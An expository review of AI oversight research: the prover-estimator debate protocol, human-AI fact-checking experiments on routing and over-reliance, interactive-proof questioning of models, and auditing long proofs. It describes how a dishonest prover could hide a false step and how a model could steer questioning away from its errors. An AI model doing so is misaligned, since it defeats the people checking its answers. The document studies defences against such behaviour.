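Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the critic's job so that it no longer has to find the false part. Their protocol has a prover, who defends an answer, and an estimator, who says how likely each part is to be true:

1. The prover splits the claim into parts.
2. The estimator gives probabilities for the parts, including how they depend on one another.
3. The prover chooses one part to examine next and says whether its estimate is too high, too low or about right.
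4. They repeat the process with that part as the new claim, until it is small enough for a person to judge.

In each round before the last, the protocol compares the estimate for a claim with the value implied by the estimates for its parts. In the last round, it compares the estimate with the person's verdict. If the two differ, the prover gains points if it predicted the direction of the error and loses points if it predicted the opposite direction. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

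For the very large number, the estimator can assign each of the ten ranges a 10% chance of being the only one that contains a factor. Each part of the prover's claim then has a 90% chance of being true, but the whole claim has a 0% chance because one part must be false.

Suppose a person could check a single range directly. The prover chooses one and says that 90% is too low. If the range contains no factor, the prover gains 0.1 points, and if it contains one, the prover loses 0.9. The prover can't tell the ranges apart, so its average gain from hiding the false part is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

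An honest prover who knows the answers can choose a part that the estimator got wrong. The estimator's errors can stay consistent with each other for several rounds, and the prover may lose points during that time. The stakes therefore rise each round, so that the prover wins back more than it lost once the estimator contradicts itself or a person gives the verdict.

### What the protocol assumes

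The most restrictive assumption is that an honest prover can find a stable argument, one whose conclusion isn't too sensitive to errors in any of its parts. If each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion must change with probability at most ρε, where ρ is a fixed number that is smaller for more stable arguments.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies find a drug effective, where two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove that majority, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are.

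A proof that needs every step is much less stable. If exactly one of its q parts, chosen at random, is wrong, each part has a 1/q chance of being wrong but the proof is certain to fail, so ρ equals q. Training a system with the protocol takes on the order of ρ^d debates before the scores become informative, where d is the number of rounds. For such a proof, this is q^d, which is roughly the number of steps, so narrowing the debate does not reduce the work.

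In the discussion of *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a 2025 post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, Barnes objected that proofs of this kind fall outside the theory. The definition of stability has since changed, but the objection still has force because the protocol rejects a true claim if the only arguments for it are unstable. These false alarms are safer than accepting obfuscated falsehoods, but the protocol is then little help to someone with a sound proof.

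The protocol also assumes that the honest prover can answer every question about the parts and that the estimator knows roughly as much as the prover. Irving acknowledges in the same discussion that a stronger prover could make arguments the estimator can't defend against. The estimator may also need somewhat more computing power than the prover. The bound on this extra computing grows more than eightfold with each additional part in a split, so each claim can be split into only a few parts at a time.

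Even when all these conditions hold, the guarantee applies only to average scores over many questions. It supports using the protocol to train systems to answer honestly, but the result of one debate doesn't prove that a particular answer is right.

An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error and are now co-authors.

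Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols could require Lean proofs for mathematical claims and use debate for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence. In a report on a drug, for example, Lean could check a theorem behind the statistical method, and debaters could argue over whether most of the studies support the drug.

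## People checking facts with an AI assistant

In the debate experiments, judges saw little beyond what the debaters chose to quote. A person checking a fact can usually open the sources, and an AI assistant can help by finding pages, picking out quotations, explaining what they show or giving a verdict. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested which of these make people more accurate.

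The Google DeepMind team used 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to real users. A typical sentence states that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilizers for algae. Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence, and their majority verdict served as the gold label. The experiments' participants were paid online workers who could search the web. The team had screened them for general competence but not for skill at checking facts.

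The AI checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the team had trained to check facts. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, quoted relevant passages word for word, explained what they showed and gave a verdict. The team ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded runs with badly formatted output and took the majority verdict. The checker's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that agreed with that verdict.

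### Sending uncertain cases to people

The team accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 0.62 and otherwise used the majority verdict of several people. Suppose there are 40 usable runs for each of two sentences. If the verdict on the first sentence is "accurate" in 36 runs, the confidence is 0.90 and the AI's verdict stands. If the verdict on the second is "accurate" in only 23 runs, the confidence is 0.575, so people check that sentence.

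| Who decides | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of several people | 80.6% |
| AI | 87.7% |
| AI, with people deciding uncertain cases | 89.3% |
| The same, with people shown search results and quotations | 91.3% |

The paper's appendix gives the majority vote's accuracy as 84.7% instead of 80.6%, but even the higher figure is below the AI's. Some of the people whose answers produced the 91.3% figure had taken part in earlier rounds, so practice may explain part of that gain.

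The gain in accuracy from this kind of routing is the share of cases sent to people, multiplied by how much more accurate people are than the AI on those cases. Here people received 280 sentences, 14.6% of the total. They were right on 71.3% of them and the AI was right on 60.5%, which gives a gain of about 1.6 percentage points.

Out of every 100 sentences, the AI decides 85 and gets about 78 right. People decide the other 15 and get about 11 right, compared with nine if the AI had decided them. This raises the total correct from 87 to 89. About seven of the 11 remaining errors are among the 85 sentences that no person looked at, so an auditor who uses this rule should also send people a random sample of the AI's confident verdicts.

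The team chose the 0.62 threshold using the same sentences on which it measured accuracy, so the gain for a new user will probably be slightly smaller.

### What to show the person

Next, the team compared nine kinds of help with no help. Each of the ten groups had about 72 people, and nobody was in more than one group. The table shows individual accuracy on the 280 uncertain sentences.

| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
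|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotations, explanation and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row. People who saw the AI's explanation and verdict did slightly better overall than people without help, but they were much worse at catching the AI's mistakes. Among people who were also shown the AI's confidence, accuracy was 84% when the AI was right but still fell significantly when it was wrong.

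People given only search results and quotations did better when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong. When the AI was wrong, it may still have found useful pages. Neither search results alone nor a pair of AI arguments for opposite verdicts made a significant difference in either case.

The evidence that people over-rely on the AI is stronger than the evidence that showing them search results and quotations helps. The six-point gain could be partly luck, because the study made nine comparisons against one unassisted group. In a later round with more practised people, search results and quotations no longer helped significantly. Unassisted accuracy on the uncertain sentences had risen to 74.1%, and showing the AI's full output, including its confidence, lowered it to 70.0%.

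Neither warnings nor extra pay for accuracy prevented people from over-relying on the AI. The team told people that the assistant could be misleading and labelled its verdicts as possibly incorrect. In a separate test, people could double their hourly pay by being accurate, but when the AI was wrong, those who saw its explanation and verdict still did worse than unassisted people.

None of the nine kinds of help saved time. Search results alone slowed people down most, perhaps because they had more to read.

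### Checking answers against a document

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a task closer to checking citations. They asked 162 members of the public to check answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three popular articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the whole article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and the third had an AI explanation without the article.

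| What people saw | Time per correct judgment | Accuracy | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 46 seconds | 85.7% | 74% | 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 seconds | 83.1% | 81% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 80.8% | 40% | 2% |

The last two columns are approximate because they are calculated from each group's acceptance rate and accuracy. The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, and the groups were equally confident. But people who read explanations missed more than half of the wrong answers.

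The explanations were unusually one-sided. The researchers had told the model to justify each answer, but told participants that a different AI would check it. An assistant told to look for errors might do less harm.

Showing people three paragraphs of the article was a good compromise for simple facts, such as a study's location. For lists and summaries, people with the whole article were the most accurate, but not significantly more accurate than people with three paragraphs. Claims that combine several parts of a source are hard to check from excerpts.

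Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, report a partly different result. They showed 208 people an AI's verdicts on eight claims, with two evidence documents that people could click to open in the same window. People accepted a wrong verdict 36% of the time without an explanation. With an explanation, they accepted it 32% or 39% of the time, depending on the type, but these differences were not significant.

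Every group in that experiment saw the AI's verdict and certainty, so the result doesn't show that verdicts are harmless. Explanations also reduced reading. 83% of people without an explanation opened all the evidence documents, compared with 55% to 57% of people with one. People still read far more than in earlier studies that linked to outside pages, where only 10% to 28% clicked, so an audit tool should put the passage next to the claim.

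### Results with newer models

Gemini 1.5 Pro is several generations old, and routing has worked less well with newer models. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, 2026) tested routing with GPT-5-mini on questions about facts, long passages, deception and graduate-level science. The best routing rule scored 69.3%, against 68.9% for the AI alone. The AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of questions, and the AI was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones.

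People saw GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, with explanations, on the questions where it was least confident. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's own 37.7%. Most of the gain came on questions the model had answered correctly.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study with Claude Sonnet and Gemini models, covering 3,957 questions, including ones about deception, bias and unsafe actions by AI agents. A panel of three people was right on 62.5% of the questions and Sonnet on 65.3%. A router that always picked a correct answer when either had given one would have scored 78.0%. But across the 260 set-ups tested, even the best routing rule in each scored an average of 0.3 points below the better of the two sources.

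People were again worse at correcting the models when the models helped them. One form of help showed three candidate answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short reason. The other used Gemini to split a question into smaller ones, usually with answers already filled in.

| Help | Panel's accuracy when the model was wrong, without help | The same, with help |
|---|---|---|
| Three candidate answers (Sonnet) | 36.7% | 20.6% |
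| Smaller questions (Gemini) | 36.2% | 21.8% |

When the models were right, the same help raised the panel's accuracy by 7 and 12 points. Shi and colleagues caution that they compared separate groups and did not establish that the help caused the differences. Neither study tested the DeepMind team's remedy of showing only evidence, so they support the warning about AI answers but don't show whether the remedy works with newer models.

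Sonnet and Gemini tended to make the same mistakes, so a perfect router could gain more by combining either model with people than by combining the two models.

### Questioning a model as an interactive proof

Instead of judging an answer as a whole, a person can question the model and check small parts of what it supplies. Zhang and colleagues treat this as an interactive proof, a procedure from computer science in which a weak verifier tests the claims of a powerful prover. In the classical version the verifier never makes a mistake. Zhang and colleagues allow for human error, using two quantities:

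- q is the chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly.
- e is the chance that the person carries out the check wrongly. (The paper works with 1 − e, the chance of doing it correctly.)

In the worst case, a check done wrongly always passes. A false claim then survives one check with probability at most q + e(1 − q). If these limits hold at every check, whatever happened in the earlier ones, it survives n checks with probability at most

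(q + e(1 − q))ⁿ

Suppose a model claims to have multiplied two 20-by-20 grids of numbers, A and B, to get a third grid, C. A quick test multiplies C by a random column of zeros and ones, then multiplies B by the same column and A by that result, and compares the two answers. If a single entry of C is wrong, the answers differ whenever the random column has a one in the matching place, which happens half the time. With more errors, the detection rate is still at least one half, so q is 1/2.

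In the paper's example, the person makes a mistake on slightly under 1% of these tests, and a false claim passes each one about half the time. The chance that it passes all five tests is at most 3.3%. Multiplying out the grids in full would expose any error if done correctly, but it takes longer. The example assumes that the person gets the full multiplication wrong 6.2% of the time, so a false claim could pass that often.

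Each extra test also gives a true claim another chance to fail, because the person may make a mistake or the model may give a bad reply. In the example, a true claim passes all five tests at least 91% of the time. Four tests would miss the target of accepting at most 5% of false claims, and with six or more, the calculation no longer guarantees accepting 90% of true ones. The error rates for the person and the model are assumptions, because nobody has measured them.

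Repetition helps much less when each check covers little of the claim. For random checks of the conference schedule that breaks one of its 100 requirements, q is 0.99. If the organizer has a 10% chance of making a mistake on each check, she needs 332 checks to bring the risk below 5%. If every mistake led to a rejection, a sound schedule would almost certainly fail at least one of them. Checking all 100 requirements once would be more sensible.

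Repeating a check may not help when the person makes the same mistake each time. Suppose half of all reviewers know that a certain theorem requires a continuous function. A proof that ignores this condition has a 50% chance of getting past one randomly chosen reviewer and about a 3% chance of getting past five. But if one reviewer checks it five times, the chance stays at 50%. Zhang and colleagues therefore warn that an average success rate is not enough to establish the limit on e.

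A model can also steer the conversation away from its errors. To guard against this, the person can mix follow-up questions with checks drawn at random from a list made before the conversation. The follow-up questions may help the person understand the claim, but they don't count as evidence in the calculation unless someone can show how often such questions expose a false claim.

### Long proofs and specialist sources

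No published experiment seems to have compared these kinds of help for people auditing long proofs. *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows* (2026) comes closest. It describes a controlled study in which people translated proofs into Lean with and without AI tools, but translating a proof is a different task from looking for errors in it.

Even experts who audit with an AI assistant will probably over-rely on it, because expertise reduces over-reliance but doesn't eliminate it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% for inexperienced ones. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*,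 a review of medical education, adds that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check. This matters for long proofs, which are among the hardest outputs to check.

The case for showing only evidence is weaker for research proofs. The quotations in the DeepMind study were usually a couple of sentences from ordinary web pages. To judge a step in a research proof, a reader may need to understand a theorem's conditions, the definitions behind them and the preceding argument. A non-specialist may be unable to use the right passage without an explanation. In the study by Xu and colleagues, the majority vote of people without help was right on 44% of graduate-level science questions, compared with 68% for GPT-5-mini.

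Asking questions does not make up for missing knowledge. Zhang and colleagues had one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, question another, Claude Sonnet 4.6. On graduate-level science questions, Haiku accepted 15% of Sonnet's wrong answers without a revision and 67% of its right ones. On a harder exam, it accepted 32% of the wrong answers and 25% of the right ones, so its approval did not indicate that an answer was correct. People may behave differently, but they too can only challenge claims they partly understand.

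Some specialist documents are easier to audit because the reviewer works through a list of requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested AI help for people reviewing court rulings against defendants who had not responded to a lawsuit. Reviewers with the assistant generally did better than either unassisted reviewers or the assistant alone, and they caught most of its mistakes. Checking whether a proof meets each condition of a cited theorem is similar, so a tool could show each condition beside the passage meant to satisfy it.

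Using an AI's confidence to decide which cases people check looks riskier for proofs. The faulty draft on the Manin constant passed twelve AI reviews, so a rule that sent only disputed proofs to people would have let it through.

Auditors may need an explanation when the evidence is hard to read, but they don't have to see it first. *DOCUEVAL* (Zhang, Lu and Zhu, 2025) describes a document-review tool that makes reviewers record their own assessment before it shows them the AI's. It then shows the two side by side, with excerpts from the document. This design seems sensible for proofs and specialist reports too, since auditors have to form a view before seeing a verdict and can still get help with a difficult passage. But the paper demonstrates the tool on only one research paper and does not test whether it helps reviewers catch more errors.
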